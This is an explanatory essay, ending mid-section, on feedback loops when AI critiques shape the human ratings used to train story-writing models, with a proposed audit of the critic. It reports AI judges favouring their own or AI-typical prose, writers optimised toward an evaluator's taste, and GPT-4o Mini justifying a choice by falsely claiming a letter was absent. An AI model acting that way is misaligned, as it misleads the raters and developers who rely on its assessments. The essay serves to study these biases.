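# Feedback loops when critique-assisted ratings train creative writing models

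## How critique-assisted ratings can form a loop

Critique-assisted rating is a way of collecting human judgements to train a language model. A rater reads a text and another model's comments on it, then scores the text or chooses between it and another text. Developers use these judgements in post-training, which follows pretraining on a large body of text. Post-training uses examples, preferences or rewards to turn the pretrained model into an assistant. When the texts are fiction, the critic is the model that writes the comments, and the writer is the model that developers are training to produce stories.

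The comments are there to help the rater see more. They may also change what the rater likes, and then the ratings carry some of the critic's preferences into the writer. If a later critic descends from that writer, the same preferences can go round again. (A critic's "taste" means only the regularities in what it praises and faults. Nothing here hangs on whether a model likes anything.)

### Why raters get comments at all

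A novel takes days to read, so ratings of whole novels are few and slow to collect. Raters also disagree with one another, and they may be tired by late in the book. They are likely to miss a contradiction between two distant chapters.

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an automated checker and two professional web novelists could find contradictions in fiction. A language model generated 200 stories containing a total of 1,000 deliberate contradictions. The checker, a series of prompts to OpenAI's o4-mini model, found 550. The novelists found 171 according to the paper's text, or 138.5 on average according to its table. The table also shows that about a third of the novelists' reports were false alarms, compared with 12% of the checker's.

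The novelists earned a dollar a story and got through all 200 stories within two days. These are poor conditions for reading fiction, so the gap probably overstates what a careful reader would miss. But it may be about right for the raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on human ratings. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), these raters are paid annotators, often crowdworkers or contractors, working inside managed production systems.

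People and models also make different mistakes. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) gave short stories, some with a planted plot hole, to nine undergraduate English majors and a range of models. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tied with the students at 76% accuracy. The students' errors mostly came from overlooking a detail, while the models mistook a character's bluff for an inconsistency or a fairy tale's magic for a lapse in logic. Those models are old now, but the pattern is a decent argument for pairing a human with a critic model, because the model can keep more of the text in view and the human can recognize a bluff.

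The critic also misses problems. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) notes that when an AI judge reads a whole story of 50,000 or 100,000 words, the number of contradictions it reports grows far more slowly than the story's length, because it cannot list them all. A critic for novels will catch some of the problems the rater missed, but which ones is partly luck.

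### One pair of stories, from comment to training

Suppose the prompt asks for a novella about a woman who returns to the island where her brother vanished, and the writer produces two. Story A ends with her hearing footsteps on the stairs. Story B ends with the brother home and everything explained. In an unassisted rating, a rater reads both without a critique and prefers A by a small margin.

The critic then comments on both. Its comment on B is that the brother loses his left hand in chapter 3 but ties a two-handed knot in chapter 11. Its comment on A is that the ending is flawed because the reader never learns who is on the stairs. The rater reads the comments, reconsiders, and chooses B. The dataset records this critique-assisted rating only as a preference for B over A on this prompt. Because the comments aren't recorded, nobody who looks at the rating later can tell that the comment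 on B pushed the rater towards A, or that the comment on A pushed the rater towards B and had more influence.

Next, the developers fit a reward model, which takes in a story and outputs a score. They adjust it until the stories that raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. A single pair has almost no effect, but if the critic faults open endings in thousands of pairs and enough raters go along with it, the model learns to give tidy endings higher scores.

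Next, the writer produces stories, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Without a constraint, this process can push the writer toward strange text that happens to score well, so developers usually add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The penalty grows as the writer moves away from a reference model, typically the version of the writer that existed before this training, and a number called beta sets how strong the penalty is. The penalty limits how far the writer moves but doesn't correct the direction, so if the reward model gives tidy endings higher scores, training will still push the writer toward them.

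*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that rating conditions could shift what raters reward, that the reward model would learn this shift, and that training against the reward model could amplify it. The paper claims only that the bias is plausible and testable, and it proposes a way to test it. A critic's comment is another rating condition that could affect training in the same way.

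The last step, choosing a critic for the next round of ratings, is easy to overlook because it seems routine. The obvious candidate is the model the developers have just improved, or a closely related one. If that model is now more likely to write tidy endings, it may well be more likely to praise them in its critiques too.

### OpenAI's experiment of 2022

The method began outside fiction writing. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested it on summaries of short stories, encyclopedia articles and web articles. Each summary covered one aspect of the text, such as a story's setting. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives the motive: if human evaluators systematically miss certain errors, a model trained on their judgements may learn to produce work that looks good but contains those errors.

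Labelers were asked to write as many different criticisms of a summary as they could think of, reading only as much of the passage as they needed. One group worked alone. The other also saw eight critiques from the model, with duplicates removed, ranked by the model's estimate of how helpful each one was. These labelers could see the estimates, and could click a button to adopt a critique as their own and edit it. The summaries were written by the model, by a person working honestly, or by a person who deliberately hid a flaw. Six labelers read each passage, one for each combination of summary and condition.

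Labelers made about 50% more criticisms with assistance. Because they might have been accepting bad critiques, the team asked the people who had hidden the flaws to check the results. Assisted labelers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted labelers (the standard error was 5 points for each figure). The checkers judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid and 73% of the unassisted ones, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest. Assisted labelers took only a little longer.

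Assisted labelers also rated the model's own summaries lower, giving them an average of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6 from unassisted labelers. The critic pull is the average rating with critiques minus the average rating of the same texts without them, which here is −0.7 points.

Saunders and colleagues read the drop as a sign that extra criticisms changed the labelers' sense of quality, which seems fair. It is harder to say whether the summaries deserved the lower ratings, because the 0.7 figure comes from the model's summaries, whose flaws nobody knew in advance. The check with hidden flaws used the deliberately misleading summaries. They also concede that some of the criticisms labelers found with help were fairly unimportant or nit-picky, and that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

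The same model wrote the summaries and the critiques, and it was trained jointly on both tasks. Labelers who adopted one of its critiques edited the wording only 15.3% of the time, so most of those "human" criticisms were the model's sentences, word for word. If the team had trained its next critic on them, that critic would have been imitating its predecessor. The team did not do this, and it did not train a summary-writer on the assisted ratings either, but it named the latter as a next step, to be followed by training assistants that help to train assistants.

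A summary is easier to judge than a story because a labeler who doubts a critique can check it against the original passage. OpenAI says the whole evaluation takes about ten minutes. A story can be checked against its own earlier chapters, but otherwise the judgment depends on readers, who want different things from it. Saunders and colleagues anticipated this problem. They wrote that critiques may not make sense as a training signal where labelers' preferences differ, and that it may be impossible to produce an output nobody can criticise. They also suggested that critics could help in these cases by offering criticisms, so that labelers could rank the ones they care about without having to find them all themselves.

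### Information and taste

The two comments on the island novellas moved the rater in different ways. The one about the knot pointed to something in the text that the rater had missed and could now check. The part of the critic pull that comes from comments like this is the information effect. The one about the stairs told the rater nothing new, since anyone who finishes story A knows that it stops at the footsteps. It supplied a verdict, that an open ending is a fault, on a question where good readers differ. The part of the pull that comes from adopting such verdicts is the taste effect. (A false comment that a rater believes is a third possibility, and it is plain error.)

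A developer wants the information effect, since it is the reason for having a critic. The taste effect is what makes the loop worrying.

The line between them is not always sharp. Ahuja and colleagues count a statement in a story as a continuity error if the story's other statements together imply that it is false. But they have to widen the definition to include what readers believe about the world, because the text rarely spells everything out. Readers may know that the knot in chapter 11 takes two hands, even if the text doesn't say so. A real contradiction can also be deliberate, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their checker cannot tell a mistake from the setup for a surprise. If the man with two good hands turns out not to be her brother, the critic has read the text correctly but penalized one of the book's strengths.

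Taste can also influence ratings through the choice of which true remarks to include in a critique. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a story critic on a reward that comes from human annotations of feedback quality. One of its three criteria is priority, meaning that the feedback should address the story's most critical writing issue. This sensibly keeps the feedback focused, but someone has to decide which issue is most critical. A critic that always picks slow pacing over flat dialogue can push ratings in a consistent direction even if all its remarks are true.

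### From one-way influence to a loop

Most of what could go wrong can happen without a loop. If a fixed critic sways the raters, the reward model learns the critic's preferences from their ratings, and training passes those preferences on to the writing model, where they persist. The influence runs one way because the critic doesn't change in response to the writing model.

The closest experiment on fiction is in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026). Ye and Benton started from the same scarcity of good judgement and used a strong model, Claude Opus 4.1, in place of the human expert. It wrote detailed comments on 1,000-word stories by a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and scored each story out of 100. Training the small model directly on those scores raised them by 39 points. Further training caused mode collapse, in which a model's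 outputs narrow to a few near-identical ones, and Ye and Benton stopped the run manually.

They also trained reward models on the expert's feedback, and found that its comments alone worked as well as its comments and scores together. Either way, the writer made about 80% of the possible gain, as measured by the expert's own scores. So a reward model can learn a critic's standards from written comments alone. But no human reader came between the critic and the writer, so the experiment tests only the critic's effect on the writer and leaves open how far people would have agreed with the critic.

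A true loop requires the writer model to influence the critic as well. This can happen when the next critic starts as a copy of the new writer, or when the critic is trained in response to what the writer does. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, used the training approach and tested it on creative writing, among other tasks. Their critic is rewarded when its comment identifies a real weakness, the writer acts on the comment, and the weakness shrinks. The writer then trains on pairs in which its revision beat its first draft, and the critic adapts to the new writer. The procedure raised Qwen3-8B's score on WritingBench, a test of general writing, from 72.33 to 76.72.

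By that measure the loop helped, so loops are not necessarily harmful. But all the judges were AI, both in training and in the test. The reference model was also replaced with a fresh copy of the current writer at every round, so drift was measured only from the end of the previous round. Small shifts in taste could therefore add up over many rounds, even if the shift in each round looked small.

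People who worry about the loop fear three results. The writing model's style may narrow as it drops whatever the critic tends to fault. The critic's taste may become the real objective, so that rising scores reflect agreement with the critic more than readers' enjoyment. And the stories may come to resemble one another, even if each is good by itself. This loss of variety is the hardest for raters to catch because they see only one or two stories at a time, so they can't tell whether a thousand others end the same way.

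The mode collapse in Ye and Benton's run was a severe loss of variety, but it came from optimizing hard for a single score, and a score from human readers might have had the same effect. To show that a critic's taste caused the loss, a study would have to train one writing model on assisted ratings and another on unassisted ratings of the same stories, compare what they write, and then use each model to supply the next critic. Repeated searches of preprints up to October 2026 found no such study with fiction and human raters.

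## Checking the critic's taste in fiction before raters see it

A developer can find out what the critic favours before any rater reads its comments. The basic method is to give the critic two versions of a story that differ in one known way and see which it treats better. Researchers have run many tests like this, but nearly all used AI judges, which are language models that score a story or choose between two without a human rater. A critic only comments, and a human rater makes the choice, so each result leaves open whether the same preference would appear in written comments.

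There is some reason to think it would, since Ye and Benton's reward models did as well with comments alone as with comments and scores together. But in *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) read language models' explanations of their quality ratings and found that the stated reasons did not always fit the way the models scored. Moëll also damaged texts in different ways and recorded how far the ratings fell. They fell by 2.8 points when a text's structure was damaged and 2.3 when it lost its voice, but only about 0.4 when its vocabulary was simplified. A critic might therefore complain repeatedly about word choice even if word choice hardly affects its scores. Raters would see only the comments, so a check on the critic has to look at those too.

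### Ornate nonsense

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested whether prose that only sounds literary could fool OpenAI's GPT models. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP report from March 2026, describes the tests. Heilig started with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions using words from several categories, such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate them out of 10 for literary quality. He repeated the tests many times on models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, then the newest.

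The most extreme versions meant almost nothing. One that begins "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void" got a high rating. Heilig found that the models consistently rated nonsense higher, even with reasoning turned on. When he added nonsense to an argument, the models' assessment of the argument also changed, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

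The AFP report gives no scores, so the size of the preference is unclear, and Heilig's work had not been peer-reviewed. Three sentences also give a judge little to assess except the wording, which may be why his result looks so different from Moëll's, in which vocabulary hardly mattered. A critic given a whole chapter can comment on plot and character, and it might ignore an overwritten paragraph or even object to it.

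Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved, told AFP that people may not be very different. If he is right, critique-assisted rating has a problem, because a critic that praises an obscure passage could easily win over a rater who half suspects it is profound.

Heilig had run a similar experiment in August 2025, just after GPT-5 came out, and suggested then that OpenAI had tuned the model's prose to score well with other models more than with human readers. This is conjecture, because his tests measure what the models rate highly, not how OpenAI trained them. A model could also learn to favor dense imagery from its pretraining text or from human raters. Heilig told AFP that such effects can pass from one version of a model to the next, and that he saw this in his tests. The effect persisted from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which is consistent with his account, but the same thing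 could happen if OpenAI trained each version in much the same way.

After publishing the first experiment, Heilig noticed that GPT had started calling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had modified the model to recognise them, but the phrases may have ended up in the training data. Either way, a critic can pass a published test without any change in its taste, so developers should use fresh test texts and keep them private.

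### Whether writing and judgement narrow together

A feedback loop would form most easily if training changed a model's writing and its judgement in the same direction. Post-training tends to make a model's stories more predictable. If it also taught the model to prefer predictable stories, any critic related to the writer would reward that predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* by measuring two families of models as both writers and judges at each stage of training.

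The models in both families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, have 7 billion parameters, and their developers released a copy after every training stage. The first copy is the base model, which has had no post-training. The second has gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. The third has also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the model learns from pairs of answers ranked by preference. OLMo-2 has a fourth copy, trained further with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each of the seven models wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, such as one about the last phone call ever made.

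To measure how predictable a story is, Nik Khah and Bahreini fed it to another language model one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). At each step they recorded the probability p that this reader model had given to the token that actually came next. The surprise at that token is −ln p, and the story's score is the average over all its tokens:

surprise = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

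The score is in nats per token, and a lower score means a more predictable story. Leaving out the prompt distorts the measure because the first few tokens become hard to predict, which makes short texts seem highly original. One OLMo-2 story that consisted only of the word "Silence" scored 6.2 nats per token without the prompt.

The writing models' stories did become more predictable over training. Measured with OLMo-2's base model, the surprise of Zephyr's stories fell from 2.105 nats per token at the base stage to 1.581 after SFT, which means the geometric mean probability per token rose from about 12% to 21%. The surprise of OLMo-2's stories fell by less. Each family's fully trained model also assigned higher probability to the family's stories at each step from base to SFT to DPO, on all ten prompts.

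For the judging, each model compared 200 pairs of stories by the other family. It didn't write an answer. Nik Khah and Bahreini read off the probability that its next token would be "A" or "B", did this with the stories in both orders, and averaged the two. They then fitted an equation for the probability of choosing story x over story y:

probability = a + b × (difference in surprise) + c × (difference in log length)

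A negative b means the judge tends to prefer the more predictable of two equally long stories. If judgement narrowed along with writing during training, b would become more negative.

| Model and stage | Surprise of its stories compared with base | b when asked which story is "better" | Chooses a story over its scrambled copy as "better" | Chooses a story over its scrambled copy as "more creative" |
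|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | – | −0.057 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 SFT | −9.2% | −0.048 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 DPO | −7.0% | −0.064 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | −7.7% | −0.069 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | – | +0.024 | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr SFT | −24.9% | +0.023 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr DPO | −24.0% | +0.076 | 98% | 40% |

OLMo-2's models leaned toward the predictable story only slightly more at the end than at the base stage. For the average pair they judged, which differed by 0.40 nats, the lean was about 2.3 percentage points at the base stage and 2.8 at the end. Zephyr's estimates moved the other way. The estimates are rough because they come from ten prompts, and Nik Khah and Bahreini calculated that the data couldn't rule out a shift of up to 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 on the widest pairs. A 5-point lean would still be worth knowing about if it affected thousands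 of ratings. But the result counts against the simple claim that a critic related to the writer must share the writer's narrowing.

The last two columns of the table come from a competence check. A model that can't judge stories will still produce probabilities, so Nik Khah and Bahreini first tested whether each judge could tell a story from the same words in random order, with a pass mark of 80%. Every judge passed when asked which text was better, but every trained judge failed when asked which was more creative. Zephyr's SFT model picked the scrambled text 87% of the time, and Nik Khah and Bahreini think it took "creative" to mean "unusual". The other trained judges mostly answered "A" whichever text was in that position. A developer who wants a critic to comment on creativity should therefore first test how it responds to the word "creative".

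Training also made the judges more sensitive to story length and display order, which have nothing to do with quality. Judges in both families favored longer stories more strongly than before when asked about creativity. When asked which story was better, Zephyr's judges leaned further toward long stories, while OLMo-2's leaned further toward short ones. The average gap between a judge's creativity verdicts in the two display orders rose from 15 points to 37 in OLMo-2 and from 15 to 21 in Zephyr.

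These models are small, and a real critic would be far larger. The stories stopped at 220 tokens, some in mid-sentence. Predictability is only one trait, so a writer and its related critic could still share a bias toward tidy endings. No judge read stories written by a model from its own family, but a critic descended from the writer would.

The design also has the weakness that each pair set a story from one training stage against a story from another, so the stories differed in everything else that training changes, as well as in predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to fix this by making pairs from a single Zephyr model. They asked it for a response it would give a probability below 10%, and got melodrama that was no less predictable than usual. Then they raised the sampling temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common. The stories became less predictable, but one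 became incoherent, with a river that appears on a map and is missing from it a line later. They also tried pairing ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability, and two of the four less predictable stories they read had broken logic. When the two of them read eight pairs blind, they preferred the more predictable story in six. A judge that favors predictable prose may therefore be choosing the better story in pairs like these.

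### The preference for AI-typical prose

Other studies, several of which Nik Khah and Bahreini summarise, give more reason to worry about a critic that reads text from related models. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that AI judges prefer their own writing, a bias known as self-preference. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that judges also favour models related to them by training data or lineage. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) suggested that this happens because judges give higher scores than human raters do to text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. Researchers now call this familiarity bias.

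If that explanation is right, a critic descended from the writer could favour the writer's stories just because it finds those particular stories familiar, without having learned any general taste for predictable prose. Nik Khah and Bahreini showed that each family's trained model does find its own family's stories familiar, but they did not test whether it rates them higher as a result.

A judge can also favour AI prose that it didn't write. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) uses 100 stories that people had posted to a Reddit forum for writing prompts and 100 written by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In it, 115 people and one AI judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities without knowing who had written them.

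People rated the two sets similarly. For overall creativity, the human stories averaged 3.16 and the AI stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI stories scored clearly higher only on authenticity and elaboration (richness of detail). The judge rated the AI stories higher on all eleven qualities, and on six of them, including creativity and originality, it gave every AI story a perfect 5.

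The judge also did poorly at ranking the human stories. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking as the human raters and 0 means no relation, it scored 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Its creativity marks were most closely tied to its elaboration marks, while people's were more closely tied to qualities such as novelty and surprise. A critic that judged stories this way would keep recommending more detail. Formulas were no better as a substitute for readers. Tutone and colleagues tried seven, and one called the Creativity Index had almost no correlation (0.07) with people's creativity marks.

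Tutone and colleagues call the judge's preference a self-preference bias, but Llama wrote none of the stories, so it seems better described as a preference for the general style of AI prose. There are also reasons to doubt the human ratings. Each story had only about two, and noisy ratings pull correlations toward zero. Raters could choose to read in English or Italian, and 105 of the 115 were native Italian speakers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories into Italian, so many of these raters may have read the human stories in AI prose too. That could have hidden a real difference in either direction. The human stories were also unedited forum posts, so a preference for the polished AI stories would not establish a preference for AI over good human writing.

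### What a byline does to a judgement

*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) used much stronger human writing. It took 30 passages from Barbara Wright's English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each passage, and 556 people and 13 language models judged which version better matched the style. Some judges saw no author labels, some saw true labels, and some saw swapped labels.

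Without labels, the people chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time and the models chose it 49.4% of the time. Unlike Tutone and colleagues' judge, these models showed no preference for AI prose. The competing text was better this time, and the question was about matching a style, so the preference probably depends a good deal on which texts are compared and what the judge is asked.

The labels had a large effect on which passage people and models chose. People chose GPT-4's passage 47.8% of the time under its true label and 61.5% of the time under the human label, a difference of 13.7 points. Models chose it 29.8% and 64.1% of the time, a difference of 34.3 points. All 13 models favored the passage more when it was labeled as human, and the pattern held when the labels were reworded, even to "written by an award-winning AI".

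Haverals and Martin also had the models explain their choices, so their experiment is the closest of these to what a critic does. GPT-4's Cockney version used slang but mostly standard spelling, while Wright's spelled out the accent. With the true labels, the models chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 trials and praised Wright's spelling as a serious attempt at the accent. With the labels swapped, they chose GPT-4's version in 35 of 39 and called Wright's text "nearly incomprehensible" and "caricatured". Another exercise bans the letter "e". GPT-4 used it nine times, yet GPT-4o Mini justified choosing that version by claiming the letter was absent.

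To see how common this was, Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations from a second experiment, in which 14 models judged one another's versions. In each pair, the same model discussed the same two passages under true labels and then under swapped ones. Three language models coded which arguments each explanation used and which passage each argument favoured. When the labels were swapped, arguments about vocabulary, rule-following and genre favoured the other passage in about 30% of cases, compared with only 9% for arguments about clarity and 13% for arguments about novelty.

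The models wrote these explanations after choosing, and Haverals and Martin don't claim that the explanations show how the models chose. That hardly matters for critique-assisted rating, because the rater reads the explanation anyway. A critic that is told who wrote a story may give the rater confident, specific reasons that would have supported the opposite judgment if the author's name had been different.

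If the same writer produced both stories in a pair, the effect of an "AI-written" label might cancel out in a choice between them. The label could still lower the scores of stories rated one at a time, and it would distort any dataset that mixes human and AI stories. Hiding the author from the critic is worth doing because it takes almost no effort.

### An audit of the critic

No published test covers all of this for a critic of fiction, but a developer can put one together from these experiments. One way to turn the critic's comments into data is to show the comments on both versions to people who have read neither, and ask which version they expect to be better. Their answers can stand in for the critic's choice, so the results can be compared with those for AI judges. It also helps to list what each comment praises or faults, much as Haverals and Martin did with their models' explanations.

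The audit should first test whether the critic can tell a story from a damaged copy of it, because its other preferences mean little if it can't. Scrambling the words is the crudest kind of damage. Moëll's kinds are subtler and show whether the critic detects broken structure as readily as dull vocabulary. Nik Khah and Bahreini also paired each story with one written for a different prompt, and their judges chose the right story as better only 50% to 70% of the time. A critic that fails this test won't catch a writing model that ignores its prompt. The pass mark should be set beforehand, and the test should be repeated with the exact wording the critic will get in use.

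The next test compares plain prose with ornate nonsense. In Heilig's series, the passages become more ornate as they make less sense, so a critic could score the last version highly because it favors ornate prose or because it fails to detect that the text is meaningless. Four versions of each passage would separate these explanations: plain and sensible, ornate and sensible, plain and meaningless, and ornate and meaningless. The passages should also appear inside longer stories, since that is where a critic would encounter them.

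The third test, the one that measures taste, uses matched pairs of stories that differ in one stylistic trait. For the story of the woman on the island, one version would stop at the footsteps on the stairs, and the other would add a short scene in which the brother comes in, with cuts elsewhere to keep the lengths equal. Other pairs could vary the amount of description or how directly the characters state their feelings. Skilled human writers should make the changes, because Nik Khah and Bahreini's automatic edits damaged many stories. Readers who have seen no critique should confirm that both versions are coherent.

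A developer needs nearly 800 of these pairs, all independent, to have an 80% chance of telling a 55–45 preference from an even split at the usual 5% significance level. A few dozen will reveal only a strong preference. Every critic will have some preferences, so finding one doesn't disqualify the critic. The developer can use it to identify which comments are likely to produce a taste effect once raters read them.

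If the critic is given two stories at once, it should review them again with their order swapped. If it favors the story in the same position both times, its comments on that pair are useless. Giving the critic one story at a time avoids this problem but prevents direct comparisons.

The main runs should hide the author's name and remove clues to authorship from the text, such as the stray "Word count: 153" at the end of one OLMo-2 story in Nik Khah and Bahreini's experiment. A smaller run can add false labels to measure how much the critic's comments would change if a name were left in by mistake. Hiding the name still leaves the style visible, and Tutone and colleagues' judge favoured the AI stories without seeing any labels.

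The last step is to run the same tests on a critic from another model family. Otsuka (2025), in *Subjective Evaluation Profile Analysis of Science Fiction*, had six models rate ten Japanese stories in English translation over seven sessions and found five distinct patterns of evaluation. The models also differed in how consistent their ratings were across sessions, with consistency scores from 0.35 to 1.00. With only ten stories, the exact patterns may not hold up, but the differences in consistency are a good reason to run each critic several times before treating a difference between two critics as a difference in taste.

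A critic from a second model family helps only partly. When Nik Khah and Bahreini compared how familiar each story was to the two families' trained models, the results correlated at 0.68 for OLMo-2's stories and 0.80 for Zephyr's. Much of the familiarity came from a general chatbot style that both families share, so two critics may agree because they have the same blind spot. The audit therefore needs some unassisted human ratings of the same pairs. *Literary Language Mashup* (2026) compared models with human judges of very short fiction and found too little agreement for the models to replace the judges, though it describes the models as useful for a first opinion. If both critics fault the open ending but unassisted readers are evenly split over it, the developer has found a preference that the critics would add to the ratings.

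## Measuring how far critiques move human ratings

A critic's dislike of open endings affects the ratings only if raters go along with it. Several experiments have compared people's judgments with and without an AI model's opinion, but none had people rate fiction after reading a critique. They used competition entries, common-sense questions, interview excerpts and factual claims, so applying the results to a rater choosing between two stories takes some care. In all of them, people adopted much of what the model told them, sometimes when it was wrong.

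### Written reasons and matters of judgement

For *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues worked with MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that funds social enterprises and receives more applications than its staff can comfortably screen. They had 228 people screen 48 entries to a 2024 competition on health care. Of these people, 72 were staff, judges or others connected with the programme, and 156 were students or recent graduates.

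An entry had to meet five criteria. Three were factual, such as whether the product had reached the prototype stage. The other two, which the programme's staff regarded as matters of opinion, were whether the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to deserve a reviewer's time. GPT-4 assessed every entry on all five. Each screener then worked under two of three conditions: no output from GPT-4, its pass or fail verdicts alone, or its verdicts with a written reason for each. A timer counted down two and a half minutes per entry.

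| GPT-4's recommendation | Passed by screeners without AI | Passed with verdicts shown | Passed with verdicts and reasons shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 40.7% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
| Fail on a criterion of opinion | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |
| All entries | 68% | 62% | 57% |

Showing screeners GPT-4's reasons as well as its verdict made no measurable difference when it failed an entry on the facts, but lowered the pass rate by another 11.5 points when it failed an entry on a matter of opinion. Three-quarters of unassisted screeners passed the entries GPT-4 had failed on opinion, compared with fewer than half of those who read its reasons. Experts were swayed about as much as students.

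One would hope for the reverse, since a reason is most useful when the reader can check it. Some of the contrast may come from the scale, because the bare verdict had already cut the pass rate on factual failures to 18% and left little room for a further drop. But checking may have mattered too. Among screeners who saw reasons for a factual failure, those who clicked around the entry more were more likely to overrule GPT-4. (Nobody assigned them to click more, so they may simply have been the more sceptical people.)

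External judges also rated the entries, which gives some idea of whether the reasons improved decisions. In the working paper, screeners who saw only verdicts picked better entries than either of the other groups. The later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), covers 3,002 decisions. It reports that both kinds of help beat unassisted screening, but that adding reasons did not improve quality. The versions differ on whether reasons did harm, but in both, the extra compliance did not lead to better choices.

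Lane and colleagues also cautiously report signs that written reasons may increase the rejection of promising but unconventional entries. If this holds for fiction, it would hurt the most unusual stories, because critics can find more to object to in them and unsure raters have less to say in their defense.

A fiction critic might comment without giving a verdict, which could weaken its influence. Raters using it would probably also have more than two and a half minutes. GPT-4 rejected only 28 of the 48 applications, so the comparison between factual and opinion-based failures is based on few cases, regardless of how many people screened them.

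### Why faults weigh more than praise

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested arguments for and against an answer without adding a score from the model. They used 100 questions from Social IQA, which is about how people behave, and CommonsenseQA, which is about everyday facts. For each question, they had GPT-4o write one argument for and one against each of two answers, the accepted one and a wrong one. One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The accepted answer is the bedroom, and the argument against it was that many people share one. Such arguments bring up circumstances that might apply but add no evidence.

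People then read the argument for an answer, the argument against it, or both, and rated how plausible the answer was from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), giving 3,000 ratings in all. The table shows the change from unassisted ratings. The last column is the plain average of the "for" and "against" columns, for comparison with the change when people read both.

| Answers rated | Argument for | Argument against | Both arguments | Average of "for" and "against" |
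|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQA, all | +0.10 | −0.94 | −0.35 | −0.42 |
| Social IQA, right answers | −0.26 | −1.39 | −0.75 | −0.83 |
| Social IQA, wrong answers | +0.47 | −0.49 | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| CommonsenseQA, all | 0.00 | −0.76 | −0.41 | −0.38 |
| CommonsenseQA, right answers | −0.44 | −1.08 | −0.65 | −0.76 |
| CommonsenseQA, wrong answers | +0.45 | −0.45 | −0.17 | 0.00 |

Arguments against an answer lowered its average rating by most of a point. Arguments in favour barely changed the overall average, because they raised the ratings of wrong answers by nearly half a point but lowered those of right ones, and the two changes roughly cancelled. Palta and colleagues suggest that people expect an argument to tell them something they need to know, so arguing that an obvious answer is "plausible" makes it seem less obvious. Faint praise might similarly lower the ratings of a very good story.

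A critic that mostly finds fault would therefore lower scores, as the critiques of summaries did in OpenAI's 2022 experiment. An equal drop for every story would be harmless, since training depends on which stories score higher than others. But on Social IQA and CommonsenseQA, right answers started higher and lost more. After people read a case against each answer, the gap between right and wrong answers shrank from 1.76 points to 0.87 on Social IQA and from 1.94 to 1.32 on CommonsenseQA. If story ratings change in the same way, constant fault-finding would narrow the gap between good and mediocre stories, and a small influence from the critic's taste could then decide more of the comparisons.

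When raters choose between two stories, the effect of critiques also depends on whether the critic criticizes both. If it criticizes footsteps on the stairs in one story but not a brother who comes home and explains everything in the other, nearly all its influence counts against the first story.

Showing people both arguments did not restore the original ratings because they seem to have roughly averaged the arguments' effects. For wrong answers, the two effects were nearly equal and opposite, so they mostly canceled out. For right answers, both arguments lowered the ratings, so showing them together did too. A critic that lists one strength and one weakness per story may therefore look balanced and still change the ratings.

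The unassisted ratings came from an earlier study with other raters, so part of each change could reflect the different people or dates. This matters less when comparing ratings made after arguments for and against, because Palta and colleagues collected both sets themselves. A bigger limitation is that the raters judged plausibility rather than literary quality. However, people are experts in common sense and GPT-4o still changed their ratings, so paid raters seem unlikely to hold firmer views on how a novella should end.

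### Ratings that drift towards the model

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label excerpts from recorded community conversations. The main experiment used New York excerpts about health and Covid vaccination, and annotators could apply any of 20 labels, such as mistrust or family influence. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. The task is subjective, and unassisted annotators often disagree.

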